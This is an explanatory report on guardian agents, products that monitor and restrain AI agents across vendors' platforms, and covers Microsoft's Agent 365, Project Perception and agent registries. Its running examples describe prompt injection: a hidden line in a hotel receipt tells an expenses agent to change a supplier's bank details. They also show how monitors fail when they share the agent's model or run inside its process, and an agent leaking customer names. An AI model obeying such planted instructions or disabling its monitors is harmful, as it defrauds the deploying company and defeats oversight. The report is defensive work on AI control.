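# Independent guardian agents: supervising AI agents across clouds and platforms

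## What is a guardian agent, and what makes one independent?

A guardian agent is a software system that supervises AI agents and can intervene in what they do. The research and advisory firm Gartner brought the term into use in 2024, and security companies, start-ups and cloud providers now sell products under that name. An AI agent uses an AI model to pursue a goal by taking actions through software tools, with some freedom to choose the steps. For example, an agent can issue a refund, while a chatbot might explain the refund policy.

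Suppose a company uses an agent to handle travel expenses. It builds the agent on an agent platform, a vendor's environment for building and running agents. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Salesforce each sell one. When an employee uploads a hotel receipt, the agent reads it, looks up the travel rules and approves a payment in the finance system. The agent does the last two steps by calling tools, which are functions in other software. Many such calls use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely adopted open protocol for reaching tools and data sources. To confirm the dates of the stay, the agent may message a travel-booking agent on another vendor's platform, perhaps over Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for agents to find and message one another. The company can also route this traffic through a gateway, a server that receives each call before the tool does and either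 passes it on or refuses it.

Suppose someone has hidden a line of text in the receipt, instructing any software that reads it to change the hotel's bank account number in the supplier file. The model may treat that line as a normal instruction, and the agent then calls the tool that edits supplier records, without anyone having stolen a password. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (2026) describes the same weakness, in which an agent with appropriate access can still encounter a malicious instruction in an outside document and attempt something beyond its task. A guardian agent has to act after the tool call and before the supplier file changes.

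### From a prediction to a product category

Gartner (2024) used the phrase "Guardian Agents" in October 2024, in a list of predictions for IT departments. The trade publication IT Brew credits the firm with coining the term. Gartner forecast that by 2028, 40% of chief information officers would demand systems that could autonomously track, oversee or contain the results of AI agents' actions. Its main reason was a shortage of people to oversee AI, which it said in the highlights of its 2024 symposium was increasingly leading organisations to use other AI for the job.

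The boundaries of the idea were unclear. An undated Gartner explainer, *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI*, sets out three phases of development, in which guardian agents first check the quality of outputs, then observe and explain how an AI system works, and finally detect and shut down a rogue one. But it also suggests two uses that don't involve supervising an AI agent. A bank could use guardian agents to find a customer the best loan, and parents could use one to check that a newly licensed teenager had arrived safely.

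A release of 11 June 2025 was tighter. Gartner (2025) defined guardian agents as AI-based technologies that support trustworthy and secure interactions with AI, and gave them three uses:

- Reviewers check AI-generated output for accuracy and acceptable use.
- Monitors track what agents do, so that a person or another AI system can follow up.
- Protectors adjust or block actions and permissions automatically while the agent is running.

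These roles offer very different amounts of protection. In the expenses case, a reviewer would check the agent's message to the employee but could miss the edit to the supplier file, which is not part of the message. A monitor would detect the edit and raise an alert, possibly after the money had gone. Only a protector could stop the edit. The consultancy Deloitte has tried all three in lending operations, and its *Taking a first step* advises designers to specify which output each guardian supervises, which criteria it applies and what happens when the output fails.

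In June 2025 there was still little to supervise. Gartner had polled 147 IT leaders at a webinar in May, and 24% had deployed a few AI agents (fewer than a dozen), while another 4% had deployed more.

Gartner nevertheless turned the idea into a product category eight months later, with its *Market Guide for Guardian Agents*. The supplier Wayfound (2026) gives the date as 25 February 2026 and names Avivah Litan, Daryl Plummer and five colleagues as the authors. A Market Guide describes an early market and lists representative vendors without rating them. Even so, the chief executive of NeuralTrust (2026), one of the listed companies, announced that Gartner had recognised the firm as "leaders".

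Gartner sells the Guide to subscribers, and some suppliers offer licensed copies in return for a reader's contact details. Most people therefore read about it second-hand, in passages that vendors have picked for their marketing or in a summary on an unofficial wiki about agent security. The three requirements and the division of labour below come from those accounts, which do not always match. AgilePoint's download page, *Market Guide for Guardian Agents*, advertises four decisive capabilities (discovery, identity and access, information governance, policy enforcement). The wiki, Wayfound, and the identity-security company Orchid Security, in an article for The Hacker News, all report three mandatory ones under similar names, so their version is safer to work from.

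There is less doubt about the definition. The wiki and OneReach.ai's *Guardian Agents*, an article by a company that sells an agent platform, both quote Gartner as calling guardian agents "a blend of AI governance and AI runtime controls". This describes a set of controls, whereas the 2025 definition described a kind of AI that a company could use in one of three ways. The wiki's page *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)* interprets the new definition as excluding products that only monitor, without enforcing anything, which would also exclude the reviewer from the 2025 definition.

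The bundle also seems to be still largely in development. According to Gartner's summary, reproduced in Cato Networks' *Gartner® Market Guide for Guardian Agents*, guardian agents are still evolving from a collection of services into autonomous agents. Orchid Security quotes the Guide as describing today's deployments as "mainly prototypes or pilots".

### Three capabilities, applied to one call

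Take the call that would change the hotel's bank account.

**Visibility and traceability** let a company identify which agent made a call and what led to it. According to the wiki's page *Guardian Agent*, Gartner expects a catalogue of all agents, maps of the people, systems and tools each one connects to, a record of each agent's owner, and tamper-evident logs. With these, the company can tell that the call came from the expenses agent, that the finance department owns that agent, and that the agent made the call after reading a particular receipt. Orchid Security also wants logs to link each action to the data the agent read, changed or exported. Visibility alone doesn't determine whether a call is legitimate, so a company could have a detailed record of a fraudulent payment without having prevented it.

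**Continuous assurance and evaluation** happen mostly before the call. They aim to keep an up-to-date picture of each agent's security and compliance through deliberate attacks by testers, checks on whether controls work, and reports for auditors. Here, a tester might have given the agent a doctored receipt weeks earlier and seen the agent obey it. Or a permissions review might have shown that an agent meant to approve expenses could also edit supplier records, for no known reason. The company would then withdraw the permission, and the call would fail even if nothing flagged it as suspicious. If nobody withdrew the permission, the poor test result could still lead to stricter checks on the agent.

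**Runtime inspection and enforcement** act on the call while it is in progress. One check compares the action with the agent's purpose, since approving a hotel bill does not involve editing a supplier's bank details. Another compares it with past behaviour, since this agent has never touched the supplier file. A third uses outside information, such as a warning that criminals are circulating doctored receipts. The system can then block the call, hold it for a person to review, revoke some of the agent's privileges or quarantine the agent.

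Gartner also divides the components of a guardian system into sentinels, which gather context, and operatives, which act on it. The wiki's page *Sentinels and Operatives* makes this division available to readers who are not Gartner clients. Sentinels maintain the inventory, the baseline of normal behaviour, the risk scores and the threat intelligence. Operatives use that material to block an action, redirect it or pass it to a person. In the expenses case, a sentinel has already recorded that the agent never edits supplier records and that it failed last month's test. An operative at the gateway receives the call, retrieves both facts and refuses the call. It then logs the refusal as context for the next decision.

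The wiki gives two reasons for this split, which appear to be its own rather than Gartner's. The better one is that a broad assessment of an agent is slow, while a decision on a single call has to arrive in under a second or the agent becomes useless, so a component that did both jobs would do one of them badly. The other is that operatives could keep using the last known assessment if the sentinels failed. That is true, but an agent hijacked during the outage would still have its old, clean record.

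They estimate that a full deployment would combine two to four sentinel products with two to four operatives. If that is roughly right, the singular "guardian agent" is misleading, because a company would be buying several products.

### What separates a guardian from a filter or a log

A fixed rule filter applies a condition written in advance, such as that the expenses agent may never edit supplier records. It is fast, needs little compute, and gives the same answer every time. It would have stopped the call, whereas a logging tool would have recorded it and let it through.

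The filter can fail when the attack changes. If the hidden line tells the agent to read a bill for 180 euros as 480, and the agent may approve anything up to 500, no rule is broken. To catch this, a system has to compare the amount with the receipt, the price of similar stays and perhaps the employee's earlier claims, and then judge whether it is plausible. A guardian agent is supposed to make that judgement in addition to applying the rules, and to act on it as well as log it.

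A guardian agent still checks rules first, even though Deloitte complains that static rules cannot keep up with agents. The wiki reports that Gartner wants a guardian to apply its methods in order of cost, starting with fixed rules, then statistical comparison with normal behaviour, and finally a language model's judgement. OneReach.ai describes a similar sequence, but adds a small model that handles moderately unclear cases before a large one takes the hardest. It says that rules settle most events. Sending every event to a large model would slow the work and could cost a great deal. The system should still go straight to the model for a high-stakes action, an agent or user with earlier warnings, or a case that rules cannot interpret, such as a request for a phishing email to use in staff training.

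Under Gartner's definition, according to the wiki, a policy engine made entirely of fixed rules is not a guardian agent, even where it does the same supervisory job. A company could prevent the fraud by blocking the bank change with one well-placed rule and still have no guardian agent. OneReach.ai goes further, arguing that narrow permissions and clear roles, designed in from the start, reduce the need for guarding. It sells a platform on that promise, but the withdrawn permission in the expenses case works as it describes.

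### Four meanings of "independent"

Nothing so far requires a guardian agent to be independent. AgilePoint's list of representative vendors in one of the Guide's categories includes AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Databricks and Salesforce, all of which sell platforms for building agents. Salesforce's *secure agentforce with trusted services* promotes Salesforce Guardian, a product that offers customers more visibility and control over agents on Salesforce's own platform. Gartner argues separately for independence, on the ground that a platform's safeguards don't extend beyond that platform. Suppliers and analysts use "independent" for at least four properties, and sellers are likely to advertise the one their product has.

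**An independent guardian runs outside the agent's own process.** A sentence in the agent's instructions that forbids changes to supplier records offers no independence, because the same model reads both the prohibition and the doctored receipt. Nadim Abdo, who heads identity and network access at Microsoft, argues in a blog post quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools* that controls must sit outside the model, where it "cannot bypass or tamper with them".

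A guardian that is separate from the agent's model may still share the agent's process, the running program with its own memory and credentials. Deloitte says developers can embed a guardian in the agent application or add it later as a stand-alone system. An embedded guardian can act quickly, but an agent that can run code in the shared program may also be able to disable the guardian's checks. Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, which Microsoft has joined, provides much more separation. UA.News' *Microsoft unveils Guardian Agents to monitor AI agents*, citing a TechCrunch report, says the platform isolates agents in protected environments and uses hardware that can track and stop them.

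A guardian agent can be independent in the sense that it is **outside the platform vendor's control**. This depends less on where the software runs than on who can change it or switch it off. Gartner means this kind of independence when it calls for a "neutral, trusted guardian agent layer" across all providers, in a passage that Orchid Security quotes.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants companies to monitor agents with separate tools that AI model developers do not control, according to UA.News. This resembles Gartner's condition but is not the same, because a model developer and a platform vendor can be different firms. If the expenses agent uses a model from OpenAI and runs on Microsoft's platform, a guardian from Microsoft meets Nadella's condition but fails Gartner's. Nadella's condition also suits Microsoft commercially, because the company can sell guardians that meet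 it.

Separate ownership does not guarantee independence either. Wayfound is a separate company, but it monitors Salesforce's agents as an official partner in Salesforce's app store, so its reach there depends on terms that Salesforce sets.

**Under the deploying organisation's control.** A guardian that is independent of the platform vendor may still belong to someone other than the organisation that deploys it. Orchid Security describes oversight as "enterprise-owned" and NeuralTrust describes mechanisms as "enterprise-controlled", but both are suppliers, and a customer who rents a supplier's cloud service owns little of it. It helps to ask who writes the policy, holds the encryption keys, keeps the logs, and can update the software or turn it off. If the supplier can loosen a check with an update, the company that runs the expenses agent has little control over its policy in practice.

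**An independent guardian runs on a different model from the agent it watches.** If the guardian reads the receipt to judge the call and uses the same model as the agent, the hidden line may work on both. A different model makes that less likely, but it is still possible because models with similar training may share weaknesses. This risk applies only to the parts of a guardian that use a model, since a persuasive sentence has no effect on a fixed rule.

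### Microsoft Guardian Agents as a test case

In October 2026, Microsoft announced a product called Guardian Agents, an extension of its security system Project Perception. In Microsoft's example, as reported by Help Net Security, an expenses agent encounters suspicious instructions and attempts an unrelated action. The system removes the agent's permission to approve expenses but lets it continue reviewing them. If the risk rises further, the system can isolate the agent or stop it.

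The product does well on location because its restrictions work through identity, permissions, networks and the runtime environment, all outside the model. Microsoft also gives each agent its own identity, separate from the user's.

On vendor control, whether a guardian is independent depends on which agent it supervises. If the expenses agent runs on Microsoft's platform, Microsoft supplies the platform, the registry of agents and the guardian, so the guardian is not independent of that agent. But Microsoft's tools also discover 60 types of agent that employees run on their own machines, including Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Microsoft's guardian is independent of Claude Code in this respect, because Anthropic has no say over the guardian. The neutral layer that Gartner describes would need this independence from every agent in the company, which a firm that sells an agent platform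 cannot offer.

Customers have partial control. They set the policies within which permissions expand or shrink, and they can require human approval for more serious actions. Microsoft says people keep control over objectives and consequential decisions. But Microsoft writes and updates the software that scores the risk, and the restrictions depend on that score.

It is harder to tell whether the guardian uses a different model from the agent it judges. Montenegro (2026), in *Microsoft’s Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert*, reports that Microsoft launched Project Perception together with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, its first model specialised in cybersecurity, and TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* (2026) says that the system combines several models. With several models in use, the one judging an agent will probably often differ from the one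 driving it. They could still be the same for a particular agent, so a buyer would have to check case by case.

A company could easily end up with the opposite profile if it wrote its own guardian, ran it on its own servers and kept the keys and logs, but saved effort by having it call the same commercial model that drives the expenses agent. No platform vendor could interfere with that guardian, but because both agents use the same model, one hidden line in a hotel receipt might still fool both.

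## Why is it not enough for each platform to supervise its own agents?

In November 2025, Microsoft announced Agent 365, a system for keeping track of agents and limiting what they do. Microsoft promised that it would help customers govern agents from any source, including other companies' platforms. In *Enterprises Should Augment Microsoft Purview and Agent 365 With Independent AI TRiSM Controls*, a report from December 2025, the Gartner analysts Avivah Litan, Max Goss and Lauren Kornutick argued that Microsoft could not do this alone. Purview is Microsoft's set of tools for protecting and auditing data, and AI TRiSM is Gartner's abbreviation for AI trust, risk and security management. Most of the report's argument applies to any vendor that hosts agents and also sells the tools for supervising them.

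Kiteworks' *Gartner Just Said What We've Been Thinking About AI Governance* describes Gartner's report in some detail. Kiteworks has a commercial interest in Gartner's conclusion because it sells a control layer that sits between platforms, but it concedes that Microsoft's tools work very well for a company that uses only Microsoft's products.

### From registration to a neutral layer

Gartner's argument starts from the fact that, in late 2025, Microsoft's products could properly supervise only the agents they had on record. Their deepest auditing and protection features required an agent to have an entry in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. Microsoft had basic visibility at best into agents without one. Registration was opt-in, so the agents most in need of supervision could be left unregistered. Microsoft has since changed much of this.

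A more lasting limit is that a vendor has little control outside its own systems. According to Kiteworks, Gartner states that no cloud provider can enforce runtime control over agents once they operate across another provider's environment. To stop a call in progress, a control has to be on the call's path. If an agent on AWS calls a database on AWS, the whole path runs through machines that AWS operates, so Microsoft can't put a control there unless AWS and the customer provide a place for it. Despite this technical limit, Microsoft can still refuse to send a request to the AWS agent or discard the answer.

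A vendor can extend its supervision to another platform by agreement, but that platform has to offer an interface and the customer has to grant access through it. A later Gartner report, from March 2026, predicted that some third-party providers were "likely to avoid outsourcing agent security to Microsoft" (quoted in TechTarget's *Microsoft 365 E7 adds AI governance; prices draw critiques*). Later events partly contradict this prediction. In November 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that it was extending its agent identities to eleven outside platforms, including those of AWS, Google and Salesforce.

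Gartner concluded that only a neutral guardian layer could enforce "universal registration and routing". This means every agent would have a record, wherever it ran, and every action would pass through a point where the company using the agents could inspect and block it. This is a prediction about products that Gartner described two months later as mainly prototypes or pilots.

It is also the weakest step in the argument, because a neutral supplier doesn't operate AWS's servers either and needs the same interfaces and permissions as Microsoft. For example, the identity company Okta offers a registry that can import agents from AWS, Microsoft and Salesforce. Its instructions tell administrators to create credentials with each provider and grant read-only permission to list the agents there, which doesn't allow Okta to stop them. Neutrality might still help if AWS were more willing to open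 its systems to a firm that doesn't compete with it. That advantage would be commercial, and Microsoft's eleven connections suggest that it may be small.

Some of the gaps Gartner identified would remain under any supervision layer, because even a neutral gateway can't inspect traffic that never reaches it. An insider could pause the program that sends a laptop's traffic through Microsoft's network checks, use a device the company doesn't manage, or run an unregistered agent.

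### One purchase across four systems

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent, on Microsoft's platform, has to order pumps. It queries a stock agent on AWS to find out how many are available. The stock agent queries a Salesforce agent to find out which customers have pumps on reserve, and the supplier's agent to get a price for making up the shortfall. The purchasing agent gets back a quantity and a price, and places an order in the finance system.

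Now suppose the stock agent copies the customers' names and order sizes into its price request. The supplier learns who is waiting for pumps and how badly the manufacturer needs them. Nobody has attacked anything, and every agent has stayed within its permissions.

The table shows the most each platform could do, given where each agent runs. It assumes that the company has registered its own agents and switched on logging and inspection wherever an agent sends or receives a message. It also assumes that the company has connected AWS and Salesforce to Agent 365, and that those connections report activity, which Microsoft says only some do.

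| Handover | Microsoft | AWS | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent asks the stock agent for a quantity | Sees and logs the request and reply; can block either | Sees and logs the request and reply; can block either | Sees and logs nothing; cannot intervene |
| Stock agent asks the Salesforce agent about reservations | May receive a record of the call afterwards; cannot block it on its way | Sees and logs the request and reply; can block either | Sees and logs the request and reply; can refuse, or leave out the names |
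| Stock agent asks the supplier's agent for a price | May receive a record of the call afterwards; cannot block it on its way | Sees and logs the request and reply; can block either | Sees and logs nothing, even if the message contains data from Salesforce |
| Purchasing agent places the order | Sees and logs the order; can block it or hold it for approval | Sees and logs nothing; cannot intervene | Sees and logs nothing; cannot intervene |

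The supplier's platform can log the price request and refuse it, but those logs belong to the supplier.

Microsoft's log of the exchange contains a harmless question and answer, and Salesforce's log contains a permitted request from a known agent. Only AWS is well placed to stop the leak, because the names reach the stock agent on AWS and leave from there.

A company might therefore catch this leak with AWS's controls alone, but only if the check on AWS included a rule that suppliers must not receive these names. The company may have written that rule only in Salesforce, or as a Purview label on a document. Kiteworks points out that such labels are only instructions, which do nothing unless something at the destination enforces them. The company could write the rule again in AWS and keep the two versions aligned by hand. That is manageable for one rule on two platforms, but much harder for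 thirty rules on five.

The leak would also be hard to reconstruct afterwards. An investigator would need some shared reference to match entries from three separate consoles, and the entries might arrive late or not at all. Gartner reported in December 2025 that Microsoft 365 could delay log entries by up to 72 hours and limited its logging during busy periods. Kiteworks notes that attacks often cause such periods.

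### How far platform-native controls reach now

Companies no longer have to opt in to register most agents they build with Microsoft's own tools. According to Microsoft's *Connect existing agents*, Agent 365 automatically includes agents from Foundry, Copilot Studio and Agent Builder, Microsoft's main environments for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Agent 365 integration*, Foundry agents are included only if they are published and the customer subscribes, so an unpublished experiment might not appear.

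Gartner complained in March 2026 that companies could not give an Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's form of identity for agents, to agents created before that kind of registration existed. Companies had to rebuild those agents or leave them outside Agent 365's policies. Microsoft also withdrew an earlier registration interface on 15 June 2026. Its *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* warned that agents registered only through that interface would stop functioning unless administrators registered them again.

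When Microsoft's Agent 365 went on general sale on 1 May 2026, a preview feature let it list agents on AWS and Google Cloud. IT Brief New Zealand reported that the ability to start, stop and delete those agents would follow. By June the feature also covered Salesforce and the data company Databricks. Under Microsoft's instructions from that month, an administrator enters credentials for the other platform and then presses a button to copy its agents into the registry. Scheduled updates were not yet available, so an agent created on AWS after an update would be missing from the registry until someone pressed the button again.

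An agent can be in the registry without Microsoft being able to follow its activity. Microsoft's *Third party agents* has separate columns showing which partner agents are registered and which are also observable. In the July Gartner report *Agent 365*, Hayashi (2026) found the product effective for Microsoft-based agents but saw a security gap for the rest. For those, Agent 365 relied on a software development kit, code that developers have to build into an agent. Hayashi recommended adding platform-neutral controls.

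The features Microsoft announced in November remove much of that work. A company connects a platform once, and Agent 365 then copies that platform's agents into the registry without changes to their code. Each agent automatically gets an Entra Agent ID. On some platforms, Agent 365 also records what someone asked the agent to do, which models, tools and other agents it called, and whether it succeeded. The company can then apply supported access policies to the agent and revoke its access. Microsoft offers all this as a preview, and the capabilities vary by platform. It expected to finish extending the identities in December.

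Gartner's claim about borders now needs a qualification, because Microsoft could learn much more about the price request than it could in 2025. It would still have no control on the path between AWS and the supplier. An Entra identity controls the agent's access only to systems that check it with Entra. If the company revokes the stock agent's Entra access, the agent should lose access to any files it uses in Microsoft 365, but it could probably keep using a stock database on AWS, because AWS granted that permission separately.

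Microsoft can act against agents on employees' Windows computers without the consent of the agents' makers, because it controls the operating system. In announcing the May release, Microsoft (2026) said that its security and device-management tools, Defender and Intune, would find OpenClaw, an agent that people install for themselves, on Windows machines and block common ways of running it. @IT's *MicrosoftがAIエージェント管理で新製品 「野良AI」使用者の特定、ブロックに対応* (2026) reports that Defender could also stop a coding agent partway through a task if it showed signs of leaking data, though only in preview. Which agents a vendor can supervise thus depends more on which machines it controls than on who made the agents. Microsoft can supervise Claude Code on an employee's Windows laptop, but may be largely unable to supervise an agent that the employer built itself if it runs on AWS.

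AWS and Salesforce have no counterpart to Windows. The instructions from Microsoft and Okta show that AWS and Salesforce let an outsider list the agents on their platforms, as Google lets Microsoft do. These instructions only cover information flowing out of those platforms, so they don't show how far AWS, Google or Salesforce could supervise an agent on Microsoft's. But the limit Gartner described would apply to those three companies too. In the purchasing example, AWS can stop the stock agent from replying, but it can't hold back an order that leaves from Microsoft's platform.

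The 72-hour log delay may be out of date. Microsoft now says that it continuously updates a risk score for each agent, but the log could still be late or incomplete even if the score is current. A company that relies on the log can test it by having a harmless agent open a marked file and timing how long the log entry takes to appear, once on a quiet day and once under heavy load.

Gartner also found that at least half of organisations kept many employees on E3, a cheaper Microsoft 365 licence, while Purview's advanced controls had historically required the more expensive E5. The same company could therefore supervise some employees' use of AI much more closely than others'. Agent 365 costs another $15 per user per month unless the company buys the new E7 licence, which includes it. *First Take* (Goss, Martí and Wilson, 2026), the March report that TechTarget quotes, advised customers to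 wait until the features had matured. *Agent 365* (Miller, 2025), an analysis updated in June, still found some features in preview and described the product as a set of features from several Microsoft services.

Microsoft reports, however, that Gartner named it a Leader in the first Magic Quadrant for AI agent management platforms, a ranking of suppliers. Its product could be one of the best of this kind and still cover only some of a customer's agents.

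### Nadella's argument and Microsoft Guardian Agents

On 10 October 2026 Microsoft made its own case for separating agents from the controls on them, when Satya Nadella published the essay *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* on X. Its central demand, quoted in NDTV Profit's *AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats* (2026), is to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". The supply is the AI model, which a company may buy from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The authority is the power to decide what the model can access, what it can do and when it must stop.

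Nadella argues that engineers could trace the behaviour of older programs to particular lines of code, but nobody can reliably trace an AI model's output to particular training data or to settings inside the model. Companies nevertheless give these models sensitive data and let them take critical actions. He wants companies to treat a model like an employee with privileged access, who could make a mistake or be influenced by someone else. Mint's *Most trustworthy AI system demands least inherent model trust* quotes him tracing this remedy to a security principle from the 1970s, that a program should not be able to change the limits placed on it.

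He turns this into seven principles. One is that a separate model or independent mechanism should help verify any high-impact action an AI system recommends. Another requires tamper-resistant records that people can read, so that a company can reconstruct events without relying on the model's own account. An authorised person should also be able to stop a model mid-task.

Microsoft could satisfy all of this while running both the platform and the controls. But one of Nadella's reasons is that companies shouldn't rely only on assurances from the developers of AI models, and a customer could say the same about assurances from the owner of a platform. A TechCrunch writer called Microsoft's approach self-serving, according to Under30CEO's *AI Agent Security* (2026).

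Microsoft announced Guardian Agents on 19 October. According to The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*, sensors in Microsoft's identity, data, device, cloud and network tools detect an agent, and the system assigns it an identity, a contained place to run, and a set of policies and permissions. The same sensors feed a risk score. Teams of AI agents in Project Perception then supervise what the agent does and respond as the score rises. TechRadar reports that blue agents investigate threats, green agents carry out fixes, and red agents probe the company's defences for weaknesses.

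The announcement included three main controls. Dynamic Permissions gives an agent only the authority an approved task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. The purchasing agent might receive permission to order pumps this afternoon and lose it once the order goes through. It could never receive authority its user lacks. Dynamic Agent Risk estimates how dangerous an agent currently is, based on its configuration, the resources it can reach, the damage it could do, and signs that it is drifting from what the user or the organisation intended.

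Dynamic Conditional Access adjusts an agent's restrictions as that estimate changes. Help Net Security reports that, short of isolating or stopping an agent, the system can let it keep reading but block it from writing, limit the data it can reach, restrict its network connections, or require a person's approval. The company can shut out a misbehaving agent without changing the access of the employee who uses it.

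In the same announcement, Microsoft added 35 types of local agent to those its tools can discover, bringing the total to 60. Companies can add the agents they discover to a registry that Project Perception shares with Agent 365, so that IT and security staff work from the same records. Microsoft says it can apply policy to an agent even if nobody originally integrated that agent with its security tools. However, the figure of 60 doesn't measure Microsoft's control over agents in other clouds.

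In the purchasing example, these controls would help most with the purchasing agent. If the supplier's reply contained a hidden instruction to order ten times as many pumps, the agent's risk score might rise and the system could hold the order for approval. Signals from AWS might also raise the stock agent's score. But Microsoft could block the price request only by having AWS enforce the restriction or by restricting something the stock agent needed from Microsoft.

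Some supervision also depends on AI agents watching other agents, which not everyone considers safe. Matthew Flug, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told TechTarget that using one agent to monitor or correct another "exponentially increases the risk". Nadella also warns against "nested black boxes", where one opaque model works inside an opaque system while another opaque model monitors it, according to Business Today's *Satya Nadella flags ‘black box’ AI risks*. Microsoft responds by surrounding the models with fixed controls, so that a model may help judge the risk but a conventional mechanism withdraws the permission.

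It is only partly clear what customers could buy a month later. Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026) reports that Project Perception became generally available at Microsoft's Ignite conference in November, but it gives no price and does not mention Guardian Agents separately. Dynamic Agent Risk moved only to preview, so not everything announced in October was ready for full use. Nex Panamá's *Microsoft celebra Ignite 2026 e impulsa el «ecosistema frontera»* (2026) reports that Windows gained a way to contain agents on each device under Agent 365's policies, and that the financial company BNY was exploring Project Perception.

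The cost of running agents may also vary with use. Microsoft's Autopilot, an agent for continuing tasks, uses metered credits, and the company had not yet announced final rates, according to Under30CEO's *Copilot for Business Becomes Microsoft's New Office Front Door*. Autopilot is a separate product, so its pricing does not indicate what Guardian Agents will cost.

### When one platform's controls may be enough

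How much this matters depends partly on how many companies run agents on several platforms. Microsoft, which sells a product that connects them, says many do but gives no figure. Its example is a sales team building in Salesforce, a data team in Databricks and developers on AWS. Futurum Group's *Microsoft Agent 365 Turns Shadow AI Into a Governed Asset Class* argues that a system governing only its vendor's own agents has limited value where outside agents are spreading, but this is an analyst's judgement rather than a count.

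Microsoft's published figures are not enough to estimate how many companies need a supervision layer across platforms. Its customers have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May 2026, but that total does not show how many of those customers use a second platform. In CRN's *Microsoft’s Vasu Jakkal On Why AI Agents Need Human-Level Security Controls*, Jakkal says that 29% of the organisations Microsoft surveyed reported employees using unsanctioned AI tools, but such a tool might be an ordinary chatbot or an agent running on the company's usual platform.

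A single platform's controls may well be enough for a company that builds all its agents there, keeps their data and tools there, and manages its employees' computers. Will McKeon-White of the research firm Forrester told TechTarget that organisations building on Microsoft's Copilot agents "desperately needed" the capabilities of Agent 365. Such a company would gain little extra coverage from a neutral layer, but might still want an independent check on Microsoft. Flug expects platforms to build in governance, so that an agent has its controls before anyone deploys it. That would work best where every team used the same platform.

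Even a company with agents on several platforms might need only one platform's controls if serious harm could occur only on that platform. In the purchasing example, a wrong quantity from the stock agent or an inflated price from the supplier costs the company nothing until the purchasing agent places the order, and Microsoft's controls can hold that order while an employee checks it. But the leaked customer names do damage as soon as the supplier receives them. The supplier already has the names by the time the purchasing agent gets its price, so Microsoft's controls can't prevent the leak.

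## How could every agent be found and registered?

A company can't withdraw permissions from an agent it doesn't know about. In TechRadar's *Govern AI agents before they go rogue*, Joe Logan, chief information officer of the software company iManage, writes that few organisations know exactly how many agents they run, what each is allowed to access, or who is accountable for it. He wants a process that records every agent in use, including those that teams haven't reported.

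Registering an agent means recording its identity, owner, purpose, permissions and location, and keeping the record current. Most of the work is in finding agents and updating their records, rather than in creating the records.

### From a sighting to a retired record

Suppose someone in an insurer's accounts department builds an agent on AWS that emails customers about unpaid premiums. She names it "invoice-bot-2" and doesn't tell the IT department. It sends its emails through a Microsoft 365 account she named "AR Helper".

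The company may discover this agent several times. AWS's interface lists it as invoice-bot-2. Microsoft's sign-in log shows it as AR Helper, active at 3 a.m., and the customer database's log shows it as an unfamiliar program that reads overdue accounts every night.

Someone then has to work out that these are all the same agent. The names don't show this, so the company needs firmer evidence, such as the AWS role (a set of permissions that a program can use) that appears in the database log. If only invoice-bot-2 uses that role, two of the sightings match. The link to AR Helper is weaker. Its emails go out a few seconds after each database query, so it may be the same agent, but someone should ask the accounts department before merging the records. Merging two different agents' records would hide one of them. Missing a match is also risky, because the company might shut down invoice-bot-2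 and leave AR Helper's access to the mail system open.

Shared credentials make it likely that separate agents will be registered as one. If five agents use one AWS role, a log that records only the role makes them look like one agent. In December 2026 AWS previewed identities that tell such agents apart, according to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*. The preview covers agents in Bedrock AgentCore (AWS's services for running agents) and programs on another AWS hosting service.

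The company also has to decide what counts as one agent. At the end of the month, a hundred copies of invoice-bot-2 might run at once, and some might start temporary helpers. The inventory stays readable if the agent has one record with its running copies listed underneath, but the logs still have to distinguish the copies. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that a new AWS service, IAM for Agents, gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity.

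Each agent then needs an owner. A platform can often supply the name of whoever created the agent, but that person may have changed jobs. The owner should be someone who can explain what the agent is for and has the authority to switch it off, with a second person named in case the first one leaves. The company can restrict an unclaimed agent and wait for complaints, which is reasonable if the agent sends payment reminders but a bad idea if it might be running payroll.

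Verifying an agent's identity ties its record to the software that is running. Any program can call itself invoice-bot-2, so a name isn't enough to identify it. In AWS's preview, the service that hosts the program supplies information about it, and AWS uses that information to issue an identity. This process, called attestation, makes impersonation harder, but a genuine agent can still obey a malicious instruction.

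The insurer can now give the agent its own credentials and withdraw any it has borrowed. According to inside-it.ch's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*, agents often work with an employee's permissions, a practice IAM for Agents aims to replace. Separate credentials let the insurer cut off the agent without locking out the woman who built it. The record has to list both the AWS role and the Microsoft account, because revoking one leaves the other working.

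Three months later, a colleague switches the agent to a cheaper model and lets it offer payment plans. Its name, owner and credentials stay the same, but any earlier safety tests are out of date. To detect these changes, the registry needs either an alert from AWS or a regular comparison between its record and the agent's live settings. A new model or permission should require new approval, but a reworded description probably shouldn't.

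When the company retires the agent, it should revoke the agent's credentials, stop it and cancel whatever schedule starts it before marking the record as retired. Deleting the record first would leave an unregistered agent emailing customers. The company should keep the retired record on file, because an investigator may need to know a year later what invoice-bot-2 was.

### What a usable record contains

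Microsoft's *Discover and inventory existing agents in Agent 365 Registry* warns that a security team without a central inventory can't tell which agents are active, who created them or what data they access. Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026) adds the agent's model, its tools, its permissions, the limits on its spending and the constraints on its behaviour, which together make up what the research firm terms a composite identity. With the steps above, that suggests roughly these fields:

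- a permanent identifier, and every other name or identifier that platforms and logs use for the agent
- an owner, a deputy, and the person who approved the agent
- its purpose
- the platform and account, or the device, where it runs, and the address and protocols for calling it
- its model, instructions and tools, with the date each last changed
- the data and systems it can reach, its spending limit, and the actions that require a person's approval
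- its credentials, who issued them and when they expire
- the other agents it calls
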